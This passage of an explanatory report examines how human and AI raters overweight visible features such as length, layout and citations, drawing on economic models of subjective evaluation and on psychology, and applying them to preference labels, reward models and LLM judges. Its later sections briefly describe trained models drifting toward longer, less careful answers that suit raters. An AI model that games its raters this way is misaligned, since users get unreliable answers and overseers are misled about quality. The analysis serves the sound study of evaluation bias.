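# Favouritism toward observable outputs in subjective evaluation by human and AI raters

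## What does it mean for a rater to favour observable outputs, and when is it a mistake?

Favouritism toward observable outputs is the tendency of a human or AI rater to reward the easily visible parts of a piece of work more than they deserve. It can arise whenever someone judges quality without an objective measure, as when a manager appraises staff, a teacher marks essays, or a contractor compares two answers from a chatbot. Economists and psychologists have studied it in people for decades. It is now a practical problem for AI too, because developers train language models on such judgements, made by both people and other models.

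Suppose somebody asks a chatbot whether two common medicines are safe to take together. One answer has nine hundred words, with headings, a table and eleven citations, but it gets the interaction wrong because the study it relies on was about a different drug. The other answer is three sentences long and correct. A rater who is not a pharmacist has three minutes to say which is better. In that time she can notice the length, layout, tone and presence of citations, and perhaps open one citation. She will probably pick the long answer, even though it is worse. It is harder to say whether she reasoned badly.

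### The basic terms

A rater's verdict in a case like this is a subjective evaluation, meaning a judgement of quality that no third party can verify against an objective measure. *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1996) presents an economic model of the same situation, in which a supervisor privately observes how well a worker does and nobody else can verify what she saw. A subjective evaluation can still concern a matter of fact. The two medicines either interact or they don't, but nobody present knows which. Where rules do not settle the score, the rater also has discretion, the freedom to decide what counts and how much.

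An observable feature is a property of an output that the rater can easily see or measure, such as an answer's length, layout or number of citations, or the monthly sales figure in a shop manager's appraisal. Hidden quality is the part of an output's value that the rater cannot check, or can check only unreliably or with great effort. Factual accuracy is the usual example. The boundary depends on who is rating and how long they have. A pharmacist would spot an error about a drug interaction in seconds, while a lay rater might find it if given an afternoon.

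In machine learning, a preference label is a record that a rater preferred one output to another, which a developer keeps as training data. In its simplest form it holds the two outputs and the verdict but not the reasons, so a choice based on accuracy looks the same as one based on layout. A reward model is a model trained on many preference labels to predict which outputs raters will prefer. The developer then uses its score to train another model, often the one the public uses. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to score or compare outputs directly, in place of a human rater. It works faster and more cheaply than a person, but without some means of looking things up it has the same trouble checking the eleven citations.

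Researchers have reported something like the medicine case when people rate AI answers. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators scored answers from several anonymised language models over three rounds. As the tasks grew denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong but well-formed answers as credible. Both the tasks and the scoring form changed each round, so the study doesn't show how much any one feature affected the scores, or whether relying on it was unreasonable.

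### Favouritism, inference and overweighting

At least three different things could bring the rater to the long answer.

The rater might favour an answer because she likes whoever produced it. Economists usually use "favouritism" in this personal sense, to mean rewarding someone beyond their performance because the rater likes them. Prendergast and Topel model this formally, with a supervisor whose private feelings toward a worker affect her report. If our rater marked up the long answer because she knew it came from a company she admired, its length and citations would not have caused the higher mark, and hiding the company's name should remove the effect.

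Or she might have no feelings about the producer but know from experience that answers with references tend to be more careful. This is sound inference from visible evidence. Employers do much the same when they know little about new workers and judge them by years of education. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and Altonji and Pierret (1997) also call it "rational stereotyping" in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*. The inference can be wrong in a particular case, and unfair to the individual, and still be the best guess the evidence allows.

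Or she might give the citations more credit than her own evidence supports. Overweighting means giving an observable feature more weight than it would have in the best estimate of quality from the available information. We can apply this definition only if we can say what the best estimate would be.

### What an unbiased rater would do

Let the quality of an output be

q = v + h

where v is the quality that the rater can see (clarity, say, and coverage) and h is the quality that she cannot (accuracy). Measure both as distances from the average, so that an ordinary answer scores zero on each. The rater sees v exactly. Of h she gets only a signal, s = h + noise, which stands for the impression she forms from three minutes of reading and perhaps one opened reference. Let h have a variance of 1 across answers and the noise a variance of 3, and let both follow the normal distribution, independently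 of each other and, for now, of v.

How far should she trust the signal? It varies partly because answers really differ in accuracy (variance 1) and partly because of noise (variance 3). Only a quarter of the variation reflects anything real, so she should move her estimate of h by a quarter of the signal: 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. Her best estimate of the whole is

v + 0.25s

Visible and hidden quality count equally toward q, but a rater who makes no error will still move the estimate four times as far for a point of visible quality as for a point of apparent hidden quality.

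In the medicine case, suppose the long answer has v = 2 and h = −1, and the short one has v = 0.5 and h = 2. Their true qualities are 1 and 2.5, so the short answer is much better. Even if the rater's impression of accuracy happens to be exactly right for both, she cannot know that, so she must discount it as she would any impression that noisy, here to a quarter of its value. She therefore estimates 1.75 for the long answer and 1.0 for the short one, and wrongly picks the long one. Yet over many such pairs, no other use of the same evidence would give her smaller squared errors.

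Often the visible and the hidden go together, since writers who lay out an argument carefully also tend to check it. Write this link as h = 0.4v + u, where u, again with variance 1, is the part of hidden quality that visible quality does not predict. Now the rater expects 0.4v of hidden quality before she has formed any impression of the accuracy. The signal corrects that expectation by a quarter of the surprise:

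0.4v + 0.25(s − 0.4v) = 0.3v + 0.25s

Add v itself and the best estimate is

1.3v + 0.25s

The correct weight on visible quality is 1.3, made up of 1 for its own value and 0.3 for what it predicts about the rest. That is now 5.2 times the weight on the signal, and a rater overweights visible quality only by giving it more than 1.3.

That extra 0.3 is a spillover effect, in which a measured result on one dimension shifts the subjective score on another. A manager who sees strong sales and then marks up "teamwork" may be doing this arithmetic without knowing it. Spillover is a bias only when it exceeds what the link between the two dimensions supports, though people often treat it as a bias by definition.

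Length and citation counts may be worth nothing in themselves. If so, the 1 drops out and the 0.3 stays, so a worthless but informative feature should still get a weight above zero. The right weight is zero only when the feature has no link with quality, or when the rater has already checked everything it could indicate.

In the earlier case without a link, if v has a variance of 1, the best estimate has an average squared error of 0.75. A rater who overweights v, putting 1.5 on it instead of 1, raises that error to 1.0. She would have had the same error if she had ignored her impression of accuracy and scored on visible quality alone, at its proper weight.

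When a rater gives a preference label by choosing between two outputs, only the ratio of her weights matters. Someone who scores by v + 0.1s ranks every pair the same way as someone who scores by 2.5v + 0.25s. Neglecting the hard-to-check evidence and overweighting the visible evidence therefore produce the same labels.

The benchmark also moves with the quality of the evidence. Kusterer and Sliwka (2023), in *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, give the general rule for a supervisor who sees n noisy samples of a worker's performance. The weight on the average of the samples should be

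n × (variance of true performance) / (n × (variance of true performance) + variance of the noise)

and the rest of the weight should go on the average performance that she expected beforehand. With variances of 1 and 3, one sample earns a weight of 0.25 and four samples earn 4/7, or about 0.57. Applied to the rater above, with each "look" an independent signal of hidden quality, the rule gives these weights:

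| Situation | Best weight on visible quality | Best weight on the signal of hidden quality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link, one look | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
| No link, four looks | 1 | 0.57 | 1.75 |
| Link of 0.4, one look | 1.3 | 0.25 | 5.2 |
| Link of 0.4, four looks | 1.17 | 0.57 | 2.05 |

Ratings are often criticised for leniency (being too high) and centrality (crowding near the middle of the scale). The rule justifies some centrality, because a rater who sees a brilliant piece of work through a lot of noise should give it only a moderately good score. It doesn't justify leniency, because the best estimate is right on average. In their model, Kusterer and Sliwka get a general upward shift only by adding a separate term for the supervisor's concern for the worker.

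### Telling inference from bias

A finding that longer answers get higher scores is, on its own, almost no evidence of bias. If v has a variance of 1, the sound rater's scores in the linked case correlate with visible quality at 0.94. A rater who overweights visible quality, giving it 1.6 instead of 1.3, produces a correlation of 0.96. Nobody could distinguish the two raters using ordinary data. If a rater in the unlinked case gives a weight of 0.2 to a purely decorative feature, one with no value and no link to anything, its correlation with her scores is only about 0.18, but all of it is error.

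In *Human Perception of Performance*, for example, Pappalardo, Cintia and colleagues (2017) trained a model to predict the marks that reporters from three Italian sports newspapers gave to players over 760 top-division football games. From 150 technical features of a player's game, the model made predictions that correlated with the marks at about 0.55. Adding context, such as the result and the bookmakers' expectations, raised the correlation to 0.68, not far below the 0.76 correlation between two newspapers' marks. About 20 features accounted for nearly all of the model's predictive power. The most important was goals for forwards and mainly the team's goal difference for defenders and midfielders.

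The data show what the marks track, but they don't establish the researchers' conclusion that observers "are biased towards diverse contextual features". A log of passes and tackles records little of a defender's positioning, and the researchers acknowledge that the logs may miss important aspects of play. If goal difference reflects some of that missing information, a reporter who lets it influence the mark could be making a sensible inference. Without a measure of what the defender contributed, we can't tell whether the reporter is biased.

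A better test changes the feature and keeps the content the same. For example, researchers can show some raters the medicine answer as plain text, show others the same words with headings and bullet points, and compare the scores. Accuracy, topic and producer are the same in both groups, so any difference must come from the presentation. Preferring one presentation of the same content over another is a style bias, and this design measures it directly in both people and LLM judges.

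The experiment does not establish that the preference is a mistake. The rater doesn't know that the experimenter has cut the link between layout and care. If well-organised answers really are more accurate outside the experiment, she should give the formatted version some extra credit, about 0.3 per unit in the linked case above. Her preference counts as overweighting if she could check all the content herself, if she knew that a coin toss had decided the formatting, or if the effect is larger than the real link supports. Testing that last condition requires measuring the link, which the experiment doesn't do. The experiment is also harder to run for length or citations, because they are much harder than headings to add without changing the content.

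A rater can also overweight visible quality because of a mistaken belief. If she thinks the link between visible and hidden quality is 0.8, when it is really 0.4, she will reason correctly from that belief to 1.6v + 0.25s. This is overweighting if she could have learned better from her own experience, but it has nothing to do with a fondness for headings. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, study the same problem in discrimination by group. They argue that inference from false beliefs can be mistaken for taste, for accurate inference, or for a combination of both. In their review of the economics literature from 1990 to 2018, fewer than 7% of the empirical papers considered false beliefs. An experiment that changes only the formatting can't distinguish these causes either. The difference matters because feedback can correct a false belief but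 may do little about a taste.

Comparing ratings with verified quality follows the definition of overweighting more closely. If a score is the best estimate from what the rater saw, nothing she saw can predict her errors, because she could have used anything that did to improve the score. Pharmacists could check a few hundred answers to see whether those with many citations score higher, on average, than their verified quality. In the linked case, answers with v = 1 have an average true quality of 1.4. The sound rater's average score for them is also 1.4, made up of 1.3 for what she sees and 0.1 from the signal. The rater who uses 1.6 instead of 1.3 gives them an average of 1.7. This comparison doesn't require knowing either rater's private impression. The same check also measures the strength of the link, which was missing from the formatting experiment.

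The comparison is reliable only under certain conditions. The verification has to cover every aspect of quality. If the pharmacists check only accuracy, a rater who rightly gives credit for clarity will look biased. The answers have to resemble those the rater normally sees, or her sensible weights will misjudge a set chosen to be tricky. Ratings and quality also need a common scale. Even then, the comparison can miss a rater who neglects the hidden evidence. In the unlinked case, v + 0.1s gives the right average score at every level of v, even though it ignores most of the information in the signal.

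Kusterer and Sliwka could compare ratings with true performance because they chose a task with a known answer. In their online experiment with 780 participants, workers typed out text from hard-to-read images, and true performance was the share they got right. Supervisors saw only a random subset of each worker's results but had to rate the worker's overall performance. Kusterer and Sliwka distinguish the squared gap between a rating and true performance from the rating's informativeness, which is how well someone who knows about the biases could still predict true performance from it. If a supervisor rates everyone one point too high, for example, the squared gap is larger but the ratings are just as informative.

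Another test is to vary how precisely raters can observe quality. In the same experiment, some supervisors saw one sample of a worker's performance and others saw four. Sound inference puts more weight on more precise evidence, and the supervisors did the same. Ratings from those who saw four samples varied more with the observed performance and were more informative. Altonji and Pierret's *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination* (2001 version) applies the idea to wages. It predicts that as firms learn about a worker, wages should depend less on easily observed characteristics such as education and more on hard-to-observe characteristics that are correlated with productivity. The linked rows of the table above show the same pattern, with the weight on visible quality falling from 1.3 to 1.17 as the number of looks rises from one to four.

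If a rater's weights do not change when her evidence improves, she is not doing inference. The most revealing test is to give her the pharmacist's verdict and see whether citations still raise the score she gives. Once she knows the accuracy, the 0.3 that citations earned as a clue should disappear, and any weight that remains is either the value she places on citations for their own sake or an error. A shift in the right direction is weaker evidence that she is weighting citations correctly, because a rater who goes from 1.6 to 1.4 is responding to evidence but still overweighting. Better information about accuracy may also remind her that accuracy matters, which would shift her weights without any inference.

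### Why raters might overweight what they see

Psychologists offer two main accounts. Attribute substitution, which Kahneman and Frederick (2002) proposed in *Representativeness Revisited*, fits the medicine case more directly. Someone who has to assess one attribute (the target) instead assesses a related attribute that comes to mind more readily, and reports the result as if it were an assessment of the target. For example, a rater asked which answer is more accurate judges which looks more thorough. Kahneman (2002) says in his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, that people who do this understand the question but don't notice that they are answering a different one.

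The lecture's strongest evidence is an experiment that Kahneman ran with Amos Tversky. Graduate students in psychology read a sketch of "Tom W.", an orderly, rather mechanical person with a taste for science fiction, and ranked nine fields of study by how likely he was to be in each. The experimenters told them that a psychologist had written the sketch when Tom was in high school, using personality tests of dubious validity. In the terms used above, the signal was nearly all noise, so the students should have ranked the fields by how many people study each one. A second group ranked the fields by how closely Tom resembled a typical student, and a third estimated the size of each field. The sketch suited the smaller fields (the correlation between resemblance and estimated size was −0.65), so good inference would have produced a negative correlation between likelihood and resemblance. The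 actual correlation was 0.97. The students relied on the sketch far more than was reasonable, since they knew it was poor evidence but ranked the fields as if it were excellent.

Kahneman's other illustration comes from perception. People judge the distance of a mountain partly by how blurred it looks. Blur is a good cue, but it leads people to overestimate distances on hazy days and underestimate them on clear ones. Observers know whether the day is hazy and could correct for it, but mostly they don't. A rater may likewise know that a citation proves little by itself and still give the answer a higher score for it. On Kahneman's account, the impression forms automatically, and the slower, deliberate check on it either never happens or adjusts too little. Time pressure and having to do something else at once both weaken that check, and a rater with three minutes for eleven citations faces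 both.

The substitute can also vary. In a survey of students that Kahneman describes, answers to "How happy are you with your life in general?" had almost no correlation with the number of dates in the past month. When the question about dates came first, the correlation rose to 0.66. If the same effect occurs with rating forms, asking about formatting before asking for an overall score could lead raters to base that score on formatting.

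Kahneman considers the objection that people may simply have understood the question differently. He replies that educated respondents are very unlikely to have a concept of probability that coincides with similarity, which seems right for Tom W. The reply is weaker for ratings of quality, because "Which answer is better?" has no agreed meaning, and a rater who counts a clean layout as part of being better is not substituting anything. Overweighting is easier to demonstrate when the instructions specify what quality includes.

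The other account, evaluability, is about attributes that the rater can see but cannot interpret. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both would pay more for the bigger one, but students who saw only one would pay more for the intact one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, whereas everyone knows that a torn cover is bad, so in separate evaluation raters rely mostly on the cover.

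Hsee then tested a prediction from this idea with two invented candidates for a programming job in a language called KY. One had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs, and the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students rated how clear an idea they had of what each number meant, giving the grades 3.7 and the programs 2.1 on a four-point scale. As predicted, the more experienced candidate got higher salary offers when students saw both candidates, but the one with better grades got higher offers when each student saw only one.

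This is not obviously a mistake. Someone with no idea whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary has good reason to give the number little weight, and seeing a second dictionary gives her new information. The preference Hsee (1998) found in a later experiment is harder to justify. People who saw only one set of dinnerware judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones and a few broken ones. The owner of the larger set could throw the broken pieces away and still have more intact pieces. People who saw the two sets side by side preferred the larger one.

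In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, Sunstein (2018) points out that the experiments leave open whether either separate or side-by-side evaluation is reliable. They therefore don't show that raters should always compare outputs side by side, as they do when they produce preference labels. Comparison also helps less with the medicine answers than with the dictionaries, where the number of entries was printed and comparison made it meaningful. Putting two medicine answers side by side makes their length and citations easier to compare, but it doesn't help the rater see which one gets the interaction right. At best, she notices that they disagree and learns that at least one is wrong.

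The result of the formatting experiment also depends on whether each rater sees one version or both. Kahneman warns that when the same person sees every version of an item, the variation itself is a cue that the experimenter thinks it matters. A rater who gets the same text with and without headings can see that the headings are the only difference to judge. Her choice may be a poor guide to how much headings would have changed her score had she seen only one version, so estimates of style bias from paired choices may differ from those based on separate scores.

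## Why does discretion let bias into evaluation?

The raters described so far were trying to pick the better output, and any errors came from how they read the evidence. Discretion allows another kind of error, because a rater whose judgement nobody can verify can believe one thing and report another. Economists who study subjective evaluation have mostly written about such misreporting, and the favouritism in their models is toward particular people. Their models are still relevant to favouritism toward observable outputs because they explain why an employer who distrusts its raters may reward only what it can count.

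### Why organisations allow discretion

Paying people purely on measured results has often gone wrong. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) describe several cases in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*. At H.J. Heinz, division managers received a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year, so they shifted the timing of shipments and prepaid for services to produce steady increases. At Dun & Bradstreet, salespeople earned commission only when a customer bought a larger subscription than the year before, and the company later faced lawsuits alleging that they had overstated customers' past usage. Sears paid mechanics in its car-repair shops based on the profits from repairs customers authorised. The mechanics misled customers into unnecessary repairs, and California officials prepared to close the shops across the state.

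A supervisor close to the work can often see what output figures leave out, so many firms base part of workers' pay on her judgement. Lincoln Electric, a maker of arc-welding equipment, paid its workers about half their income by the piece and the other half as a year-end bonus. The bonus was based on supervisors' ratings of dependability, quality, output, and "ideas and cooperation", even though workers had already been paid for output by the piece. Baker and colleagues think including output was useful, because a supervisor who knows a worker's conditions can use the bonus to correct errors in the piece-rate pay. But output may also have been included simply because supervisors found it the easiest item to rate, and the case doesn't show which explanation is right.

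No court can enforce a bonus for cooperation. Baker and colleagues assume that a firm pays such a bonus only while its reputation is worth more than the money it would save by refusing. Suppose the bonus is $5,000 and the firm discounts the future at 10% a year. Refusing to pay saves $5,000 once, but afterwards nobody believes the firm's promises and it has to rely on its objective measure alone. The firm will therefore pay only if combining the bonus with the measure earns it at least $500 a year more than the measure alone. If the measure improves until the difference is less than $500, workers stop believing the firm will pay the bonus.

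A good objective measure can displace subjective judgement even when that judgement is fair and useful. But when the measure alone is too poor to make the job worth offering, improving it makes the employment relationship more valuable, so the firm can credibly promise a larger subjective bonus.

### A supervisor with favourites

Prendergast and Topel ask what happens when the supervisor is not fair. In their model she privately observes a worker's performance,

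y = effort + talent + noise

where "talent" means how well the worker suits this particular job, which nobody knows beforehand. The firm uses her report both to set his pay and to decide whether he should stay in the job or move to a different one.

The supervisor cares about her own pay plus η times the worker's pay. For a worker she likes, η is positive, and for one she dislikes it is negative. It averages zero, and only she knows its value. If nothing held her back she would exaggerate without limit, so the firm makes its own noisy observation of the worker and deducts a fine from her pay:

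½λ × (her report − the firm's observation)²

Here λ is the price of bias. The worker's pay rises by τ for each point in her report, so τ measures the stakes.

When she writes the report, she doesn't know what the firm has observed. She starts from her best guess of it and adds a bias, b. Each point of bias gives the worker τ, which is worth ητ to her. It also raises the fine she can expect by ½λb², on top of whatever she will pay because her guess was off, which she can't change. She therefore chooses b to maximise

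ητb − ½λb²

A little more bias brings her ητ per point and costs her λb per point. She stops where the two are equal:

b = ητ/λ

Suppose she values an extra dollar for the worker at 20 cents (η = 0.2), each point of the report is worth $100 to him, and λ is $20. The bias is then 0.2 × 100/20 = 1 point. He gets $100 he didn't earn, which she values at $20, and her expected fine rises by $10. If the firm doubles the stakes to $200 a point, the bias doubles to 2 points and his unearned pay quadruples to $400. A worker she dislikes just as strongly loses the same amounts. If she has no feelings about the worker, she adds no bias, whatever the stakes.

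The exact proportion comes from the squared fine, which Prendergast and Topel chose to keep the algebra simple. Any fine that gets steeper as the gap widens would still make her bias grow with the stakes. Prendergast and Topel also cite psychological research in which supervisors distorted their ratings more when money depended on them.

### Compressed and lenient ratings

Her best guess of the firm's observation is not simply what she saw herself, because some of that was noise. It is

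θy + (1 − θ) × expected effort

θ is the weight that a sound rater gives to one noisy observation, and it equals 0.25 with the variances used earlier. A worker who appears to be 8 points above the expected level therefore gets a report only 2 points above it, before any bias. The supervisor predicts the firm's observation only to avoid a fine, but because that observation is centred on the worker's true performance, predicting it is the same as estimating true performance. If workers did not differ in talent, θ would be zero, and she would report the expected level no matter what she had seen.

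Prendergast and Topel point out that any rater, even one without favourites, has this incentive if somebody will check her report against another person's observation.

A firm that knows θ can undo the compression by paying more for each reported point. If θ is 0.25, it would have to pay four times as much per point to give the worker the same incentive. That also makes the bias four times as large, by the formula above.

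Their supervisor's likes and dislikes cancel out across workers, so she is not lenient overall. *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression* (Golman and Bhatia, 2012) explains leniency with a manager who wants her ratings to be accurate but feels worse about underrating someone than about overrating them. In its example, competence averages 50 with a standard deviation of 8, and the error in the manager's observations has a standard deviation of 6. One worker looks like a 60 and another like a 40. Because her observations are noisy, she moves her best estimates toward the average, to 56.4 and 43.6. But she considers it six times worse to underrate than to overrate, so she adds 5.1 points to each estimate and gives ratings of 61.5 and 48.7.

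The less certain the rater is, the more points she adds. If the error had a standard deviation of 12, she would add 7.1 points. So if her best estimates for two workers are the same, the one whose work is harder to observe gets a rating about two points higher. This leniency rewards work the rater can't check, so it works against favouritism toward observable outputs.

### The case for rules over discretion

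A firm can counter favouritism by raising the fine or by making pay depend less on the supervisor's report. Prendergast and Topel first hold the fine fixed and ask how heavily pay should depend on the report relative to the firm's own observation.

If the bias were just extra noise that the firm could not reduce, the firm should weight each source in inverse proportion to its error variance. If the supervisor's observation has an error variance of 1, her bias adds another 1, and the firm's own observation has an error variance of 4, then her report should count twice as much as the firm's observation, because 4/(1 + 1) = 2.

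But the bias b rises with τ, so the report becomes less reliable as the firm relies on it more. As long as bias does more harm than good, the firm should therefore give the report less weight than its accuracy alone would justify, and give more weight to measures that nobody can corrupt.

The most extreme case is risk-neutral workers, who care about their average pay but not about how much it varies. Their effort depends on the total reward for an extra point of performance, so the firm can get the effort it wants by basing pay on any mix of the supervisor's report and its own observation. Noise in pay costs the firm nothing, because these workers don't mind risk. But putting weight on the supervisor's report creates bias, which leads the firm to put people in the wrong jobs. The best weight on the report is therefore zero, and the firm's own observation determines all of the variable pay,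 even if it is the less accurate measure.

In the example above, the report's share of the weight in setting pay falls from two-thirds to zero. The firm still uses the report to assign jobs, and can trust it there because the supervisor can no longer benefit her favourites by distorting it. The report is now unbiased and deserves four times the weight of the firm's observation, but using it to set pay would bring the bias back. The firm therefore has to commit in advance to ignoring the report when it sets pay, even though the information is good.

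This is overweighting in the sense defined earlier, except that the firm does it knowingly, to counter its supervisors' personal favouritism. No one in the model thinks the measurable part of the work is more important, or mistakes it for the whole.

A measure can limit favouritism even if it reflects performance poorly, as long as it is hard to corrupt. Prendergast and Topel give the example of seniority, which no supervisor can falsify but probably has little to do with effort. They cite a finding that only 14% of non-union firms based layoffs on productivity alone. They also describe an economics department that gives tenure to junior staff who have published six refereed articles, one of them in a top-five journal, and pays little attention to what senior colleagues think of the research. In another department, staff earn points for publishing in certain journals, and their pay rises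 depend only on those points. Both departments supposedly adopted these policies in response to earlier favouritism.

Suppose supervisors' feelings vary more toward women than toward men, so a woman is less sure what kind of supervisor she will get. The model then predicts that, if bias is harmful on balance, firms will rely more on objective measures when they pay women. Prendergast and Topel note that Claudia Goldin found women working in occupations that rely more on such measures. Her finding fits the prediction, but women avoiding jobs where they expected unfair treatment would produce the same pattern without any decision by firms.

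A rule does not always mean that somebody had favourites. Baker and colleagues discuss a composite law firm that the consultant David Maister created for teaching. When the firm was small, its three founders knew everyone's work and divided the profits as they saw fit. Decades later, a committee of seven divided them. Partners complained that its judgements were too subjective, so it turned to billable hours, fees collected and seniority. Baker and colleagues attribute the change to the firm's size, which made it hard for anyone to judge what a partner contributed. If they are right, the committee had good reason to give these measures more weight simply because its own impressions had become noisier. An outsider who saw only the rules could not tell whether the committee adopted them for this reason or to remedy favouritism.

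Evidence on such theories in general is also inconclusive. In a survey of research on incentives, Prendergast (1999) called the evidence "mixed" on whether real contracts vary as the theories predict.

### When favouritism is worth having

The case for rules depends on favouritism being harmful on balance, which Prendergast and Topel don't assume. Supervisors in their model enjoy being able to help some people and hurt others, and would accept lower pay for a job that let them do it. Their enjoyment therefore counts as part of the value that the firm and its staff create together.

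If the firm can set the price of bias at its best level, and bias affects pay but not job assignments, the firm sets the worker's incentives exactly as it would without favouritism. The worker needs higher pay because he might get a supervisor who dislikes him, but the supervisor's gain is worth twice that extra pay. If bias also leads to bad job assignments, the firm charges more for it, and at that higher price it gives the supervisor's report *more* weight in pay. It may even stand by decisions it knows to be wrong.

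Prendergast and Topel cite, as a possible illustration, a 1979 survey of grievance procedures at 128 companies, almost half of which overturned no supervisor's decision during the period covered. This result is weak support, because the supervisors may usually have been right, or senior managers may have wanted to avoid conflict.

The result is also fragile. If supervisors dislike risk and the firm's own observation is very noisy, a high fine mostly punishes them for bad luck. The firm then has to set a lower fine for bias than it otherwise would, bias becomes harmful on balance, and there is again a reason to prefer rules. Even where favouritism adds value, it doesn't make the ratings more accurate, so the supervisor's enjoyment of it doesn't benefit someone who wants ratings only as information about quality.

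### Lobbying and "yes men"

Discretion also gives staff a reason to spend working hours trying to win over the supervisor who decides their promotions. Economists call this influence activity, and it wastes time even if the supervisor is honest and has no favourites. Prendergast and Topel observe that models of such lobbying lead to the same advice as their own, which is to make pay less sensitive to supervisors' evaluations and to put "excess" weight on measures that nobody can corrupt. Rules make most sense where a decision matters a great deal to the staff but hardly at all to the organisation, such as who gets the better office, because the firm then loses little by ignoring the supervisor's judgement and prevents a lot of lobbying.

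Staff may also start telling the supervisor what she already thinks. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows that this follows from the firm's need to make people work, even if the supervisor isn't vain. If a firm wants to reward an employee for looking into a question but can't check his answer, it can compare the answer with the supervisor's own opinion. An employee who expects that comparison will shade his answer toward hers, and the firm loses some of his independent information. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its employees honest.

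Supervisors can become "yes men" too. In the 1993 working-paper version of *Favoritism in Organizations*, Prendergast and Topel give this as one reason firms use rules, even rules they know waste information, instead of monitoring supervisors' decisions directly.

### When the rater pays the bonus

Unlike the supervisor in Prendergast and Topel's model, an owner who rates her own employee also pays his wages, so she has a reason to mark him down. *Costs and benefits of discretion in performance evaluation and patterns of bias* (Neubert and Schöndube-Pirchegger, 2025) models this case. The owner sees the employee's effort plus some noise, writes a report that may differ from what she saw, and pays him v for each point in the report. Distorting the report takes her some trouble. She also dislikes reports that depart from the effort she believes he made, and ψ measures the strength of that dislike.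 The employee enjoys a flattering report and resents an unflattering one.

If she chooses the bias after seeing his work, it averages

−v/(1 + 2ψ)

As with the supervisor and her favourites, higher stakes bring more bias, but here it always pulls the average down.

The employee foresees this and works less. With the values in Neubert and Schöndube-Pirchegger's numerical example, their formulas give an effort of 0.49 when pay depends on an objective measure and 0.13 when it depends on the owner's report. The owner's expected payoff falls from 0.123 to 0.013. If she could commit beforehand to a fixed rule for turning what she sees into a report, effort would return to 0.49 and her payoff would rise to 0.121. The best rule is slightly lenient, because the employee values praise and accepts lower pay in return. If he values it enough, discretion under such a rule beats the objective measure.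 Neubert and Schöndube-Pirchegger suggest that the owner could make the commitment credible by having software or a person with no stake in the result record what the employee achieves.

This comparison, though, assumes that the objective measure is exactly as informative as the owner's impression, which removes the main reason for using discretion. The figures show how expensive discretion can be when it adds no information, but they don't imply that Heinz was right to pay its managers on earnings.

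### Which parts apply to AI raters

Developers ask a paid annotator to compare two anonymous chatbot answers for the same reason that firms ask for a supervisor's judgement, which is that no formula defines a good answer. But the annotator has no worker to favour, because no one's wages depend on her choice and she doesn't know which company's model produced which answer. With η at zero, the bias formula gives zero bias at any stakes, so a developer could give her labels ten times the weight in training without making her less honest. The same is true of an LLM judge that scores anonymous outputs. Personal favouritism could return if the rater recognised the producer and preferred it, but the cause would be the producer's identity rather than the stakes.

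The owner's motive for marking people down also disappears, since a developer saves no wages when an answer gets a low score. The annotator is rather like the disinterested recorder that Neubert and Schöndube-Pirchegger recommend. In their model, however, the recorder's observations are right on average. An annotator who gives long answers too much credit is wrong on average, and having no stake in the result won't help her read the evidence better.

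The argument for rules over discretion does not carry over to annotation in this form. Prendergast and Topel stress that the firm gives the supervisor's report too little weight only because its own pay scheme causes the bias. If the bias existed regardless of the pay scheme, the firm should correct for it and make the best use of the report. They add that such rules appear only where evaluations give something valuable to the people evaluated. An annotator's taste for long answers does not depend on how the developer later uses her labels. That taste is a reason to correct the labels or trust them less, but the model gives no reason to replace them with a count of citations. Correction is also harder than in the model, where likes and dislikes cancel out across workers. If most annotators share a taste for length, collecting more labels will not average it out.

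The incentive that comes from checking does carry over, because it never depended on favourites. Suppose an employer checks the annotator's scores against a colleague's and pays her more when they are close. Take the unlinked case from before, where an honest rater who sees visible quality v and gets a noisy impression of accuracy s reports v + 0.25s. Her colleague sees the same v but forms his own impression of accuracy. Even if he is completely honest, her best prediction of *his* score is

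v + 0.25 × 0.25s = v + 0.0625s

A rater who wants to match her colleague's score discounts her own impression of accuracy twice, once because it is noisy and again because his score will depend only weakly on accuracy. An honest rater would let a 4-point lead in apparent accuracy make up for a 1-point deficit in visible quality, but she would need a 16-point lead. The same holds if the employer pays her for picking the same answer as her colleague, so the preference labels shift toward visible quality even though neither rater has a personal preference for it.

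If the colleague is also trying to match her, the weight on accuracy falls by another factor of four, to about 0.016. If every rater carries this reasoning to its limit, private impressions of accuracy get no weight, and scores depend only on what everyone can see. An LLM judge trained to reproduce one person's scores is in the same position as the annotator, even without any desire to agree, because training penalises any gap between its score and that person's.

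Checking causes this problem only when one rating is checked against another. If the employer instead compares the annotator's scores with a pharmacist's verdict on the whole answer, the annotator does best by reporting her honest estimate, v + 0.25s.

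## What happens to the work when only part of it can be observed?

This report has so far treated the outputs as fixed, but ratings can also change them. A person who knows how her work will be judged can change it to suit the rater, and training a model on ratings changes its work in the same direction. If raters give long answers slightly too much credit, they get a few verdicts wrong at first, and later the answers become longer and perhaps less careful. Economists developed a theory of this response for employees, and AI researchers have since applied it to models.

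### Effort moves toward what the employer measures

The standard account is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of their main examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder. Opponents thought a plain salary would be better, because teachers paid by test scores would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect creative thinking and clear writing.

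In the model, a teacher puts some effort into basic skills, which the school can measure, and some into higher-order thinking, which it can't. She would do some of both for a salary alone. The school can add a bonus, α, for each unit of measured basic skills.

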